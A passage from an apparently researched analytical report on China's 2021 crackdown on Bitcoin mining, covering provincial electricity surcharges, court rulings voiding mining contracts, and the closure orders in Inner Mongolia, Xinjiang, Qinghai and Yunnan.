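| Surcharge set by | Surcharge (yuan per kWh) | Total price (yuan per kWh) |
|---|---|---|
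| National notice | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Zhejiang | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| Hainan | 0.80 | 1.50 |
| Inner Mongolia | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| Sichuan, Guizhou | 2.00 | 2.70 |

At the national rate, a miner with typical machines would have kept a margin of about 0.50 yuan. Inner Mongolia's surcharge would have made the same miner lose money, and Sichuan's would have made mining unprofitable even with free electricity. These results depend on the price of bitcoin and the age of the machines, but they may explain why several provinces set rates well above the national one.

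Zhejiang's announcement of a surcharge in February 2022 confused people because mining was already illegal. Authorities in Hangzhou had to explain that the surcharge was a penalty and did not make mining legal again, according to the news site Forkast. Guizhou's surcharge worked more clearly as a fine because the province charged 2 yuan per kilowatt-hour for all the electricity a mine had used while in operation, Forkast also reported. A 10-megawatt mine that inspectors found after 100 days of continuous operation would owe 48 million yuan.

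### A low-ranking document

Chinese lawyers classify the September notice as a normative document, which ranks below laws, the State Council's administrative regulations, local regulations and the formal rules of ministries. Normative documents are not formally a source of law, but officials follow them and companies have to comply in practice. The notice did not make mining a crime. The May statement, which summarized a committee's discussion, was even less formal.

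The NDRC gave the notice more force by telling officials to treat mining as an industry to eliminate, a category in its existing catalogue of industries the state encourages, restricts or wants to eliminate. Under provisions dating from 2005, nobody may invest in such an industry, banks must stop lending to it and try to recover existing loans, and governments may raise its electricity price. The NDRC formally added mining to the catalogue around the turn of the year, according to Huanqiu's *密织防范网络,淘汰虚拟货币“挖矿*, a reprint of a January 2022 article from the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

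Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Qinghai, Yunnan and Sichuan had acted against their mines before these national rules existed. In late June, China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021) reported that the province had identified 26 suspected mining projects to shut down. The five governments relied on their own orders, their authority over state-owned grid companies and local officials, and one clause from the central government. The national rules can therefore explain very little of the fall in hashrate that summer.

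The orders were used mainly against mines that had survived or started up again. In November 2021, NDRC spokeswoman Meng Wei said the commission would next target industrial-scale mining and state-owned organisations that mined, and was considering punitive prices for miners who paid household electricity rates (Ouyang, *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway*, 2021). In 2022, Shanghai told its data centres to check themselves for mining and to return a signed pledge not to mine by 25 June. Those that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark against their public credit record (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知*, 2022). According to Huanqiu, large mines had basically disappeared by the end of 2021, so officials were increasingly looking for small or hidden ones.

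### What miners could recover in court

Before the September notice, miners could sometimes enforce their contracts in court. Some courts treated mining machines as ordinary property and upheld agreements to buy or operate them, because no law prohibited the trade. Chinese courts ruled for Genesis Mining in its equipment dispute as late as June 2021, when provinces were already closing mines.

On 15 December 2021 a court in Beijing's Chaoyang district gave the first judgment declaring a Bitcoin mining contract void. 权 and colleagues report that the court held that the law did not protect property interests arising from such a contract and that the parties had to bear the consequences themselves. The mines involved were in Sichuan. The court then wrote to the province's Development and Reform Commission about them, and local authorities promptly had them removed.

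Another Beijing case dealt directly with power cuts. In 2020 a computing company in Beijing agreed with a Shanghai company to host mining machines and keep them supplied with electricity. The power failed several times, and the Shanghai company sued for 5.3 million yuan in lost mining income. The host argued that the contract was void because its purpose was mining. The court agreed and dismissed the claim, although the companies had signed the contract more than a year before the notice. In 2023 the Supreme People's Court published the case as a model for other judges.

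A normative document cannot invalidate a contract by itself, so the judges needed an extra legal step. Under China's Civil Code, contracts that offend public order or good morals are void, and people should conduct civil activities in a way that saves resources and protects the environment. Guidance from the Supreme People's Court in 2019 allowed judges to find a breach of public order when a contract violated lower-ranking rules on matters such as financial security or national economic policy. The courts used the notice as evidence of that policy and concluded that mining contracts offended public order because mining wasted energy and went against the policy.

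Buyers could sometimes get their money back by asking a court to declare the contract void. In October 2021 a buyer in Jingyan county, Sichuan, paid 62,000 yuan for three mining machines that did not work. At the buyer's request, the court voided the purchase and ordered the seller to refund the price and the buyer to return the machines. The Civil Code provides for this kind of exchange when a contract is void. It divides any remaining losses according to fault, and courts usually considered both sides of a mining contract to be at fault. A miner who had lost months of income because the electricity stopped had nothing to return and little chance of compensation.

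These cases were all between private parties, so they do not settle whether a miner could have sued a government for ordering a disconnection. Chinese law allows companies to challenge specific government decisions in court. But a judge who would not make a host compensate a miner for failing to supply electricity was unlikely to make a province do so for cutting it off.

In February 2026, eight national bodies replaced the September 2021 notice on trading with a new one. Liao, Xia and colleagues, also lawyers at Han Kun, explain that the new notice keeps the ban on new mines and the inspection and closure of existing ones. It also keeps the rule that related contracts are void and that the parties bear their own losses.

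## Inner Mongolia closes its mines to meet an energy target

Ten weeks before Liu He's committee called for action against mining in May 2021, Inner Mongolia ordered all its Bitcoin mines to close. The region was the first of the five to act but the slowest to finish. Its mines ran on coal power and had 7.7% of the world's hashrate between September 2019 and April 2020, according to the Cambridge figures in Forkast's *China’s bitcoin miners flee Inner Mongolia ahead of crypto mining ban*. Before the order, officials had spent a year and a half trying to find out which companies were mining.

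### Cheap power and slow inspections

Some local governments in Inner Mongolia had originally invited the miners. An industrial park on the edge of Ordos, a coal city in decline, offered newcomers 30% off their electricity bills, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Day in the Life of a Worker*. Bitmain, which makes mining machines, ran a 40-megawatt mine in the city. *Inner Mongolia shutters cryptocurrency mining operations* reports that the mine had 25,000 machines and about 4% of the network's computing power at its peak. At 0.27 yuan per kilowatt-hour, a typical price for the region's mines in 2020, a mine of that size would pay about 95 million yuan a year for electricity.

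In January 2018 a national task force on internet finance told local governments to use electricity prices, land and tax to steer miners towards an orderly exit. But local governments wanted the revenue, and early efforts to curb mining "failed to gain traction at the local level", according to the Bloomberg report carried by Fortune.

The region tried again in September 2019. Five departments, including the police and the Development and Reform Commission, announced a clean-up of mining, which they called a "pseudo-financial innovation unrelated to the real economy" (translated by Teng in *Chinese Regulators Demand Cleanup of Bitcoin Mining in Inner Mongolia*). Companies were to inspect and report themselves between 3 and 25 September, and officials would follow up from 10 to 31 October, according to CoinGeek. TechNode (2019) reported that some industry watchers doubted this would achieve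 much. A mine registered as a data centre would lose its discount if it reported itself.

In November the region's industry department announced another search, this time for miners posing as big-data companies. Yicai Global's *China's Inner Mongolia to Hunt Down Crypto Miners* reports that the government had not published the results of the first campaign and still needed uniform criteria for its inspectors. Inspectors visited more than 30 big-data and cloud computing companies and concluded that 21 of them were mining farms.

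On 24 August 2020 the department acted on these findings by telling Inner Mongolia Power Group, the grid company for the west of the region, in writing to exclude the 21 farms from a market where large customers could buy discounted electricity. The company did not have to disconnect them. The list of farms, which CoinDesk obtained, included two subsidiaries of Bitmain, one subsidiary of its competitor Ebang, and the Ordos-based regional branch of the state-owned China Telecom. Kevin Pan, head of the mining pool Poolin, expected the farms, which had been paying 0.26 to 0.28 yuan per kilowatt-hour, to pay about 0.1 yuan more.

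Most mines could afford that increase. In late August 2020, the difficulty was about 17.6 trillion and a bitcoin cost about $11,700. A machine that made 20 trillion guesses per second for each kilowatt earned about 0.48 yuan per kilowatt-hour, and losing the discount would have cut its margin from about 0.20 yuan to 0.10. Older machines, which made half as many guesses for the same power, were already losing money. The price of bitcoin then rose more than fourfold, and by early March 2021 the more efficient machine earned about 1.7 yuan per kilowatt-hour, so the lost discount hardly mattered. The surcharge that Inner Mongolia later adopted was ten times as large as the lost discount.

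Large mining companies had also spread their risk. In The Block's *Bitcoin mining farms in China's Inner Mongolia region are set to face* (2020), Thomas Heller, the former F2Pool director, said the effect on the industry was uncertain because China had many more mines elsewhere. Jiang Zhuoer of BTC.TOP told Forkast that the decision had little effect on his company, which kept only a few machines in Inner Mongolia and most of the rest in Xinjiang, where he considered the mines more stable. He said the authorities already shut down mines in Inner Mongolia every winter to protect the power supply of the region and nearby Beijing.

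China Daily later wrote that 21 companies had received notices to suspend work under the 2019 campaign. These appear to be the same 21 farms, since the number matches. If so, the newspaper may have confused suspension from the electricity market with an order to stop mining. Any such order did not work, since the farms were still buying power in August 2020.

### A missed target and a deadline in April

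Energy policy made the regional government much more serious about closing mines. Under dual control, Inner Mongolia was supposed to reduce its energy use per unit of economic output, but that figure rose by 10.86% in 2018, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Communiqué on the Decrease Rate of Energy Consumption* (2019). The region missed its 2019 target too, and the central government criticised it for "serious problems with energy conservation", Forkast reported. In 2020 energy use per unit of output rose another 6.89%, according to the bureau's *Bulletin on Energy Consumption Reduction Rate of Per 10,000 yuan GDP* (2021). By then Inner Mongolia was using 5.2% of China's energy to produce 1.7% of the country's economic output, according to Dialogue Earth.

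Bitcoin mining had little to do with this failure. In a February 2022 energy-saving plan, the regional government blamed new heavy industry and strong production at existing plants. Six energy-intensive industries accounted for 92.6% of the increase in the region's energy use between 2016 and 2020. All 12 of the region's leagues and cities, the next administrative level down, missed their targets for energy use per unit of output.

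The region's leaders were under pressure to do better in the five-year period beginning in 2021. Beijing enforces such targets partly through disciplinary inspections. *Gatekeepers of the Transition* (Downie and Wallace, 2021) describes these inspections as particularly important in carbon-intensive northern provinces such as Inner Mongolia. The region planned to limit growth in its total energy use in 2021 to about 1.9%, or 5 million tonnes of standard coal (a unit of energy), and to cut energy use per unit of output by 3%.

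The draft of 25 February 2021 banned new mines and required all existing ones to close by the end of April. The regional Development and Reform Commission, industry department and energy bureau issued the final version on 9 March. That version, which the metals information company SMM translated in *Notice of Inner Mongolia Autonomous Region on Several Safeguard Measures* (2021), left the mining clause unchanged. According to Forkast, such drafts typically serve as a warning in China, and the public comment period rarely changes much.

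Mining appears at the end of a list of industries with outdated or excess capacity, and it got by far the shortest deadline. Owners of small steel furnaces had until the end of 2023, and producers of ferroalloys and calcium carbide had until the end of 2022. Those deadlines applied "in principle", and qualifying companies could replace their old plants with new ones. Miners had nine weeks from the draft, or seven from the final notice, and could not replace their old facilities with new ones.

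According to a later official count, the region had closed 45 mining projects by September 2021, for a theoretical saving of 6.58 billion kilowatt-hours a year, equivalent to 2 million tonnes of standard coal. That is 40% of the growth in energy use that the region had allowed for 2021, which shows why officials were interested in such a small industry. The saving is also about 0.8% of the region's total energy use, so closing the mines could deliver roughly a quarter of the 3% cut in energy per unit of output, provided that output barely fell. Closing them at the end of April would have achieved about two-thirds of the annual saving in 2021.

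The notice made league and city governments responsible for meeting energy targets in their areas, held their leaders personally accountable, and gave companies primary responsibility for their own energy use. It did not instruct any grid company to disconnect mines. Mine owners were therefore supposed to shut down voluntarily, and local governments, which had perhaps attracted the mines with cheap power, had to make sure they did.

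### The hotline and eight draft measures

Some mines evidently missed the deadline. On 18 May, two and a half weeks after every mine should have closed, the regional Development and Reform Commission opened a hotline for informers. According to China Banking News' *Inner Mongolia Steps up Crack Down on Cryptocurrency Mining*, the commission sought reports of mining companies, including hidden ones; mines disguised as data centres; businesses that leased land or provided other services to mines; and mines that obtained their electricity illegally.

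The commission opened the hotline three days before Liu He's committee met, so the committee's statement cannot have prompted it. On 25 May, four days after the meeting, the commission proposed eight penalties, citing both the committee's decision and its own February plan. The table summarises the penalties, using the translation in The Block's *China's Inner Mongolia set to impose eight measures on crypto mining ban* and a detail about the electricity market from Caixin's *Walls Close In on Cryptocurrency Miners in Inner Mongolia* (2021).

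| Who was covered | What the draft threatened |
|---|---|
| Industrial parks, data centres and power plants that provided mines with land or electricity | Stricter supervision under energy laws, and punishment for deliberately hiding mines, closing them late or approving projects carelessly |
| Big-data and cloud computing companies involved in mining | Loss of preferential policies and of access to the local electricity market |
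| Telecom and internet companies involved in mining | Loss of their telecom business licence |
| Internet cafes involved in mining | Suspension of business until they put things right |
| Anyone mining with unapproved electricity | Referral to the judicial authorities under criminal law |
| Anyone using virtual currency for money laundering | Referral to the judicial authorities under criminal law |
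| Anyone using virtual currency to raise funds illegally | Action under the regulations on illegal fundraising |
| Mining companies and their staff, and officials who helped or protected them | A place on the national list of dishonest persons for miners, and Communist Party disciplinary action for officials |

In The Block's translation, the fifth measure applied to anyone who privately supplied the electricity, while Caixin describes it as applying to anyone who used it. The difference mattered to power plants that sold directly to mines, although the first measure covered those plants anyway.

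CoinDesk noted that the 2019 campaign had concentrated on data centres and given miners time to phase out their operations. The new draft also included penalties for people other than miners. The manager of an industrial park could be penalised for closing a mine too slowly, and an official could face party discipline for protecting one. Park managers and officials often knew what was in a building when the grid company did not, and some could cut its power themselves. Miners placed on the dishonesty list could have difficulty opening a bank account or buying a plane or train ticket, according to The Block.

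The penalties were not yet in force. The commission was accepting comments on the draft until 1 June. In *Major Bitcoin mining hub in China issues harsh crackdown measures* (2021), the state-run newspaper Global Times described the measures as proposals, but said they were apparently the toughest against mining so far. Bobby Lee, a founder of the early Chinese exchange BTCC, told a conference that day that the key question was whether local authorities would enforce the ban.

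### Who switched off the mines, and when

The first machines went offline well before the deadline. In March, Weminer, a Beijing company that sold shares of its machines' computing power, suspended several phases of its projects because the machines were in Inner Mongolia, and stopped paying customers their earnings from those phases. Forkast reported that other farms were already moving equipment to places such as Sichuan.

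By late July, Caixin was describing projects in Inner Mongolia as successfully shuttered. The count of 45 covers the first nine months of 2021, according to BeInCrypto, citing the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. It is not broken down by month. Given the early departures and the short deadline, many of the mines had probably closed by the end of April, but the hotline and the May draft suggest that officials thought many were still running.

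The amount of electricity saved gives a rough estimate of how much mining stopped. Saving 6.58 billion kilowatt-hours over a year is equivalent to removing a constant load of about 750 megawatts. The whole Bitcoin network drew about 8,500 megawatts, so the closed mines would have made up nearly 9% of it. That is close to the region's share on the Cambridge mining map, which suggests that the closures eventually covered most of the known industry. The match could be partly coincidence, because the Cambridge share dates from a year earlier and some of the 45 projects may have mined other currencies. The national saving was also smaller than the regional one, because machines that moved to Sichuan kept using electricity there.

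Even a loss of 9% would be hard to find in the public hashrate data if it was spread over several weeks. Miners were restarting machines in other provinces and installing new ones abroad. The much larger Xinjiang outage in April also hid any other changes that month. Blockchain data therefore cannot show whether Inner Mongolia met its deadline.

Owners appear to have switched off the early mines themselves. The reports from March describe them suspending projects and moving out, and the notice put the responsibility on owners and local governments. An owner who expects a ban can do better by leaving early, because the machines can earn money elsewhere and inspectors might seize them if they stay. Inner Mongolia Power Group may have disconnected some of the mines that stayed, but its documented part in the campaign was to withdraw discounts in 2020.

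In September, the Development and Reform Commission of Bayannur, a city in the west of the region, found a mine in a government-run technology park and confiscated 10,100 machines, according to CoinDesk's *Inner Mongolia Seizes 10,100 Mining Rigs From Government Tech Park* (2021). The park was meant to support small and medium-sized businesses, and such parks typically offer tenants low rents or taxes. Officials found the mine almost five months after the deadline for closing all mines, and it brought the total to 45 mines.

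CoinDesk reports that this mine used 1,104 kilowatt-hours but doesn't give a time period. If that means per hour, each machine was drawing about 110 watts, far less than the 1,600 watts at Bitmain's mine in Ordos. Most of the machines may have been off when the inspectors arrived, or the figure may be wrong. If the figure is right, the site's 1.1 megawatts would have been much harder to notice in a grid company's records than the 16 megawatts that 10,100 ordinary Bitcoin machines would need.

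### Finding the last mines

Inner Mongolia Daily reported in 2022 that 49 mines had closed, only four more than by the previous September. Forkast suggested that either the campaign had largely succeeded or it was losing momentum. Both could be true. The first 45 mines used about 17 megawatts each on average, so a few big sites probably accounted for much of the electricity. Officials could have eliminated most of the region's mining and still have many small mines left to find.

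The 2020 inspections suggest that the search could take months. Officials announced their search in November 2019 and took about nine months to list 21 farms, even though they were choosing from only some 30 companies that had registered as large data businesses. All 21 bought power through the grid company's electricity market, so the authorities could have cut them off with an order to the company. If these farms were among the 45 that closed, the authorities had known about almost half of the 45 for eight months before the deadline and had made a political choice to raise their electricity prices instead of closing them.

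Unlisted mines were a separate problem. Forkast reported in 2022 that miners were still operating secretly in China, some scattered across rural areas and others using connections with local governments to hide. A mine with such connections can get past an inspection even when it is easy to see. The mine in Bayannur was on government property, and the 2020 list had included a branch of a state-owned telecom company. In October 2021, inspectors in Zhejiang and Jiangsu also found hundreds of miners using the electricity of public institutions, including state-owned companies and government agencies, according to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021).

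A grid company's bills would show such a miner only as part of the institution's consumption. Cutting the power would also disconnect the office or factory around it, so someone had to go inside and find the machines. In its February 2022 energy plan, Inner Mongolia still listed mining among the industries to eliminate and promised regular monitoring to keep it from coming back.

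## The orders of 9 June in Xinjiang and Qinghai

On 9 June 2021, a prefecture in Xinjiang gave the officials of one industrial park a few hours to close the mines there, whereas Inner Mongolia had given its mines nine weeks and was still finding some of them months later. The same day, Qinghai, which borders Xinjiang, banned mining across the province, although very little took place there.

### A 2 pm deadline in Zhundong

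The Xinjiang order of 9 June came from the Development and Reform Commission of Changji, the prefecture where the coal mine flood had led to the April outage. The commission told officials in the Zhundong Economic Technological Development Park to shut down all cryptocurrency mining under their administration by 2 pm that day, according to The Block's *Some bitcoin miners in Xinjiang ordered to shut down after China's crackdown* (2021). A summary by the Chinese news site 8BTC, quoted by ForkLog (2021), identifies the recipient as the park's management committee.

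The commission issued the notice on the day of the deadline. Government offices in Xinjiang usually open at about 10 am Beijing time, because the sun rises about two hours later there than in Beijing, so the committee may have had only four working hours. The Block published its report more than two hours after the deadline.

Zhundong is an industrial park that covers 15,500 square kilometres, about half the area of Belgium. It contains power plants, factories and some of the largest Bitcoin mines in China. The park generates its own electricity from coal, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Crypto Crackdown Spreads to Qinghai and Xinjiang*.

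The commission based the order on the State Council committee's statement in May and on a national regulation, the Measures for the Energy Conservation Examination of Fixed-Asset Investment Projects. Under the version then in force, a project that would use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year had to pass an energy review before construction began. This threshold equals a constant load of about 570 kilowatts, or some 350 machines like those at Bitmain's mine in Ordos, so practically every commercial mining farm needed a review. If a project started operating without one, the reviewing authority could order it to stop and correct the problem within a set time. If the owner failed to do so, the government could close the project permanently.

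This procedure fits the wording of the order. In 8BTC's summary, the committee had to suspend production at mining companies "for rectification". Sixth Tone also describes a suspension, along with inspections of the park's energy use. Formally, the mines in Zhundong were only suspended. It is unclear whether they had skipped their energy reviews or whether the commission chose the rule because it allowed an immediate stop.

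### How much mining was at stake

Xinjiang had so much mining that an order to a single park mattered to the whole network, but published figures for the region disagree. The Block put Xinjiang's share of the world's hashrate at more than 40% in April 2020. Caixin's *Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown* (2021) put it at 36% of China's mining capacity in the same month. Caixin's 36% was probably a share of the world total instead. Rauchs gave Xinjiang 55.1% of Chinese hashrate at the start of the 2020 wet season, and China had about two-thirds of the world's hashrate, so Xinjiang had about 37% of the world total. The Block's figure therefore looks too high.

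By the spring of 2021 Xinjiang's share had fallen to perhaps 30%, judging by the April outage, and miners had begun their seasonal move to Sichuan. On 9 June the share could have been anywhere from about 4%, if the region was as empty as at the low point of the 2020 wet season, to 30%, if nobody had left. It was probably well above the minimum, because June is early in the wet season.

The Block could not establish how much of this mining was in Changji, let alone in the park. If Xinjiang still had 20% of the world's hashrate and half of that was in Zhundong, the park alone would have had more computing power than all of Inner Mongolia had at the time of the Cambridge estimate.

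### Whether the machines stopped in time

The best evidence that miners obeyed comes from the mining pools. The Block's *Chinese bitcoin mining pools experience sharp hash rate drop* (2021) reports that the hash rate of four large Chinese pools fell by 11% to 30% in the 24 hours to 11:10 am universal time on 9 June. That was about five hours after the deadline, which was 6 am universal time according to CoinDesk's *Some Xinjiang Bitcoin Miners Instructed to Shut Down* (2021). The two main pools outside China held steady, so a worldwide cause such as a fall in the bitcoin price is unlikely.

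The readings do not show that the machines stopped by 2 pm. If they compare the hashrate at two moments a day apart, the machines could have gone offline at any time in between. If they are 24-hour averages, five hours without power could have lowered them by at most 22%, so the pool whose hashrate fell by 30% must have lost machines before the deadline or for some other reason.

One such reason was the move to Sichuan. BTC.TOP, which had many of its machines in Xinjiang, told Forkast that it was concentrating its Chinese operations in Sichuan because the rivers were high (*Hashrate drops as Chinese crypto mining ban extended to more provinces*). Its pool lost more than a third of its hashrate on 10 June. Some of the machines may have been offline because they were being trucked to Sichuan. Others may have stopped because of the order, which would have given their owner another reason to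 move them there.

Many mines in Zhundong therefore probably stopped on 9 June, but there is no good evidence on how many met the deadline.

Reports from the time also do not establish who turned the machines off. The order required mining companies to suspend production, and owners could have done this by switching off their machines without disconnecting the power. The park's power plants could also have cut the supply, much as coal power stations in Xinjiang had done in April. Because the park generated its own power, neither method necessarily involved State Grid. The simplest explanation is that the committee telephoned the owners and they complied, since the committee could probably have had their power cut if they had refused. This is a guess based on how the park worked, and some owners may have switched off their machines while the power plants cut the supply to other farms.

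### The rest of Xinjiang

Some news reports misreported the order to Zhundong as a ban across Xinjiang. Forkast wrote that the regional government had joined Inner Mongolia in banning mining, although the only Xinjiang order it described came from Changji and concerned Zhundong. *Another Chinese province bans Bitcoin mining* (Barrett, 2021) more accurately described an order to miners in one industrial hub. On 21 June, *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2021) listed Inner Mongolia and Qinghai, but not Xinjiang, as having ordered all their mines to close.

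No region-wide order from that summer is known. Other prefectures may have issued instructions that were never leaked. The Zhundong notice became public through a copy on the social network Weibo. The first published rules that clearly covered every mine in Xinjiang were the national ones of September.

Xinjiang had sent a region-wide order to different recipients three years earlier. In July 2018 the region's Economic and Information Commission told utility companies, which controlled the power supply, to shut down illegal mines by the end of August and report back, according to CoinDesk's *Chinese Region to Shut Down 'Illegal' Bitcoin Miners By September* (2018). A mine was illegal if it was not a registered business or used electricity without a formal contract with a utility. The commission said it would hold utilities accountable if they failed to comply. The order did not affect registered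 mines with proper contracts, and two years later Xinjiang was still China's largest mining region.

The 2018 campaign may have made the 2021 deadline easier to meet. From January 2018, utilities in Xinjiang had to report regularly on local Bitcoin mining. If they kept doing so, officials in Changji would already have known where the large farms were.

Mining in Xinjiang continued after 2021. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) cites an estimate that China still had about 14% of the world's hashrate in 2025, and several people in the mining hardware trade told the publication that much of the activity was in Xinjiang. According to Coinlive's *Mining machines in Xinjiang suddenly lost power*, the authorities cut off mines in Changji and in Hami, a city further east, in December 2025. Coinlive's unnamed sources attributed most of the shutdown to sudden power cuts.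 Large mines had therefore either remained in Changji or returned there more than four years after its commission ordered the mines in Zhundong to stop.

The size of the 2025 shutdown is disputed. Harper (2025), in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*, reported a loss of up to 100 EH/s, and a widely shared estimate was that 400,000 machines had shut down. If both figures were right, nearly all the machines would have been among the most efficient models then on sale, which seems unlikely for mines in hiding. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) put the loss at about 20 EH/s. The original claim rested partly on a one-day fall of 8% in the network's hashrate, but the daily estimate often moves that much by chance.

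### Qinghai's province-wide ban

Qinghai's order came from the provincial Industry and Information Technology Department and was much broader than the one in Xinjiang. CoinDesk published a translation of its terms. Local authorities could not set up or approve new mines, and all existing ones had to close. No company could provide a mine with premises or electricity. The department said it would punish mines posing as big-data or supercomputing centres, and told companies to have their paperwork ready for random inspections. Local authorities had to report their progress to the department's energy-saving office before 20 June.

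Sources disagree slightly about the date of the order. Forkast wrote that the province issued the notice on Tuesday, 8 June. Caixin reported that the regulator announced the closures on Wednesday, 9 June, and CoinDesk, Sixth Tone, The Block and TechNode's *More Chinese provinces crackdown on crypto mining, digital yuan trials* (2021) also give Wednesday. The 9th is the better-supported date. Officials may have signed the document a day earlier, which would explain Forkast's version, but nothing else supports this.

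Qinghai had 0.26% of the world's hashrate in April 2020, according to the Cambridge figures in The Block. If its share was the same in 2021, its mines drew about 22 megawatts, roughly half as much as Bitmain's site in Ordos had used. This estimate could be too low, since miners in Qinghai may have hidden their location and others may have arrived from Inner Mongolia in spring 2021. But TechNode also considered the province's mining relatively small.

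Most of Qinghai's generating capacity is renewable, so CoinDesk's description of the province as a coal-based mining hub is misleading. However, a mine owner there told Sixth Tone that his power came mainly from solar and wind by day and from "wind and thermal power" at night.

Sixth Tone reported that in May the central government had reprimanded seven province-level areas, including Qinghai and Xinjiang, for failing to control their energy use per unit of output in the first quarter. Closing Qinghai's mines could do little about this, because at 22 megawatts they would have used about 190 million kilowatt-hours a year, around 0.25% of the province's electricity. But the province lost almost nothing by banning them, and the ban let officials respond to Beijing's complaints about both energy and Bitcoin in one document.

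### Whom the orders addressed

The 2018 order in Xinjiang is the only one of the three below that is known to have told utilities to act.

| | Xinjiang, July 2018 | Zhundong, 9 June 2021 | Qinghai, 9 June 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued by | Regional Economic and Information Commission | Changji Development and Reform Commission | Provincial industry department |
| Main recipient | Utility companies | Officials of one industrial park | Local authorities |
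| Mines covered | Unregistered mines and those without power contracts | All mines in the park | All mines in the province |
| Time limit | End of August, to shut down mines and report | 2 pm the same day, to stop mining | Before 20 June, to report progress |
| Electricity | Utilities to shut down illegal mines | No disconnection mentioned in published summaries | No company may supply a mine |

In Zhundong, the commission needed action from only one committee, which ran the park and dealt with the mining companies in that role. A deadline of a few hours was realistic because no one had to search a whole province for mines first.

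In Qinghai, local officials had to find the mines, including those posing as data centres, before they could close them. The ban on supplying electricity covered grid companies, independent power plants and landlords who passed power on to their tenants. Officials who found a mine could therefore choose whether to tell its supplier to disconnect it or tell its owner to stop. The province gave them 11 days to report on their progress but apparently set no deadline for shutting down every mine.

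Blockchain data cannot show the effect of the 9 June orders. If every mine in Qinghai had lost power that afternoon, the world's hashrate would have fallen by about 0.26%, roughly a thirtieth of the typical day-to-day change in the hashrate estimate due to chance.

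## Yunnan's inspection of small hydropower stations

Yunnan's Energy Bureau ordered an inspection of Bitcoin mines and a power cut for those using unauthorised electricity, which often came straight from a small hydropower station. Two days after the orders in Xinjiang and Qinghai, news sites wrongly reported that Yunnan was about to ban Bitcoin mining as well, and some accounts still say that it did.

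### A screenshot and its corrections

On Friday 11 June 2021, a screenshot of what looked like a notice from the Yunnan Energy Bureau spread online. Forkast reported that the province was preparing to ban mining, citing the screenshot and the mining company BTC.TOP, and CoinDesk repeated the story. The Paper, a news site in Shanghai, also reported a ban, on the word of an unnamed mining company. A few hours later the journalist Colin Wu wrote that the documents were false and that some miners in Yunnan were still running, according to the revised version of Forkast's story, Forkast's *Is Chinese province Yunnan banning cryptocurrency mining?*

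BTC.TOP's founder, Jiang Zhuoer, then denied that his company had said this. One of its employees had talked to a Forkast reporter, and Jiang could not verify the document, according to CoinDesk's *China’s Yunnan Province Did Not Order Miners to Shut Down, Despite Reports*. CoinDesk corrected its original article about four hours after publishing it. According to CoinDesk's *Corrected* (2021), the source "appears to have been a counterfeit".

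The argument that the document was forged rested on its layout, which did not look like that of real government notices. But on Saturday 12 June, the bureau confirmed to China Star Market, a state-owned business outlet, that it had told the energy departments below it to inspect all Bitcoin mines by the end of the month. The Block found that this matched the substance of the screenshot. A few days later, the bureau told Forkast by telephone that it had issued a notice ordering inspections.

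It is still unclear whether the screenshot showed the real notice, a retyped copy or a fake by someone who knew the contents. This made little difference to the miners, since neither the screenshot nor China Star Market mentioned a general ban. The first reports had mistaken an inspection for a ban, and the corrections went too far. CoinDesk's new headline said that Yunnan "Did Not Order Crypto Miners to Shut Down", but the notice required some to do so.

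### What the bureau ordered

The state-run China Securities Journal reported the terms on 12 June. Officials would immediately cut power to anyone who mined with unauthorised electricity or evaded electricity charges. Mines whose power use posed a safety risk had to close and fix the problem, according to Forkast's *Chinese province of Yunnan puts crypto mining under the microscope*. Unauthorised electricity included direct supply from stations that did not share revenue with the government. The Block understood that officials could let such a mine correct the violation, while TechNode (2021) reported only that it would have to shut down.

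An unnamed source at the bureau told the newspaper Securities Times that Yunnan might later close all its mines, which implies that the province had not yet decided to. CoinDesk's *Chinese Province Cracks Down on Unauthorized (Not All) Bitcoin Mining* (2021) reported that nobody knew how many sites would count as illegal.

*The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) still states that Yunnan and the three other main mining provinces all issued strict orders to ban mining in May and June 2021. But the news article it cites for Yunnan, Deng's *China's bitcoin crackdown*, describes power cuts only for illegal users, and closures for safety.

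A mine with a proper connection, paid bills and safe wiring could therefore continue operating, in principle. A mine on direct supply might also continue by moving to the grid. Barrett (2021), in *Another Chinese province bans Bitcoin mining—sort of*, pointed out that such a move would suit the authorities, who could cut off grid customers later. He also thought that the higher cost of grid power could curtail mining by itself. That seems unlikely at the prices of the time. In mid-June, Bitcoin's mining difficulty was about 20 trillion and a bitcoin cost about $40,000, so a typical machine earned about 1.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour, roughly twice the ordinary commercial price of electricity in neighbouring Sichuan.

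Getting a grid connection was probably the bigger obstacle, because Yunnan was short of power. After a drought, the province had limited electricity use from 10 May until the end of the month, and some tin smelters had to cut consumption. George and colleagues note that on 3 June the NDRC gave Yunnan and eight other province-level governments its most serious warning for poor performance on dual-control targets. Yushi Chen, a digital finance researcher, told Forkast that the crackdown on mining essentially followed the State Council's statement in May, though the power shortage may have contributed.

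### Finding the power stations

Mines that bought power directly from hydropower stations were not customers of China Southern Power Grid, Yunnan's grid company, so it could not disconnect them. The Energy Bureau had to work through local energy departments. These departments had to find out which stations were selling to miners, then persuade or force the owners to stop.

Inspecting hydropower stations was in one respect easier than searching for mines, because stations are hard to hide and local officials usually know where they are. Under rules that Yunnan's Water Resources Department issued in 2024, for example, county water authorities supervise the river flow at every station smaller than 50 megawatts. But a station's location does not show who buys its electricity, so inspectors had to visit. Sichuan assigned the same kind of search to its state-owned power companies a week later,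 according to The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply*.

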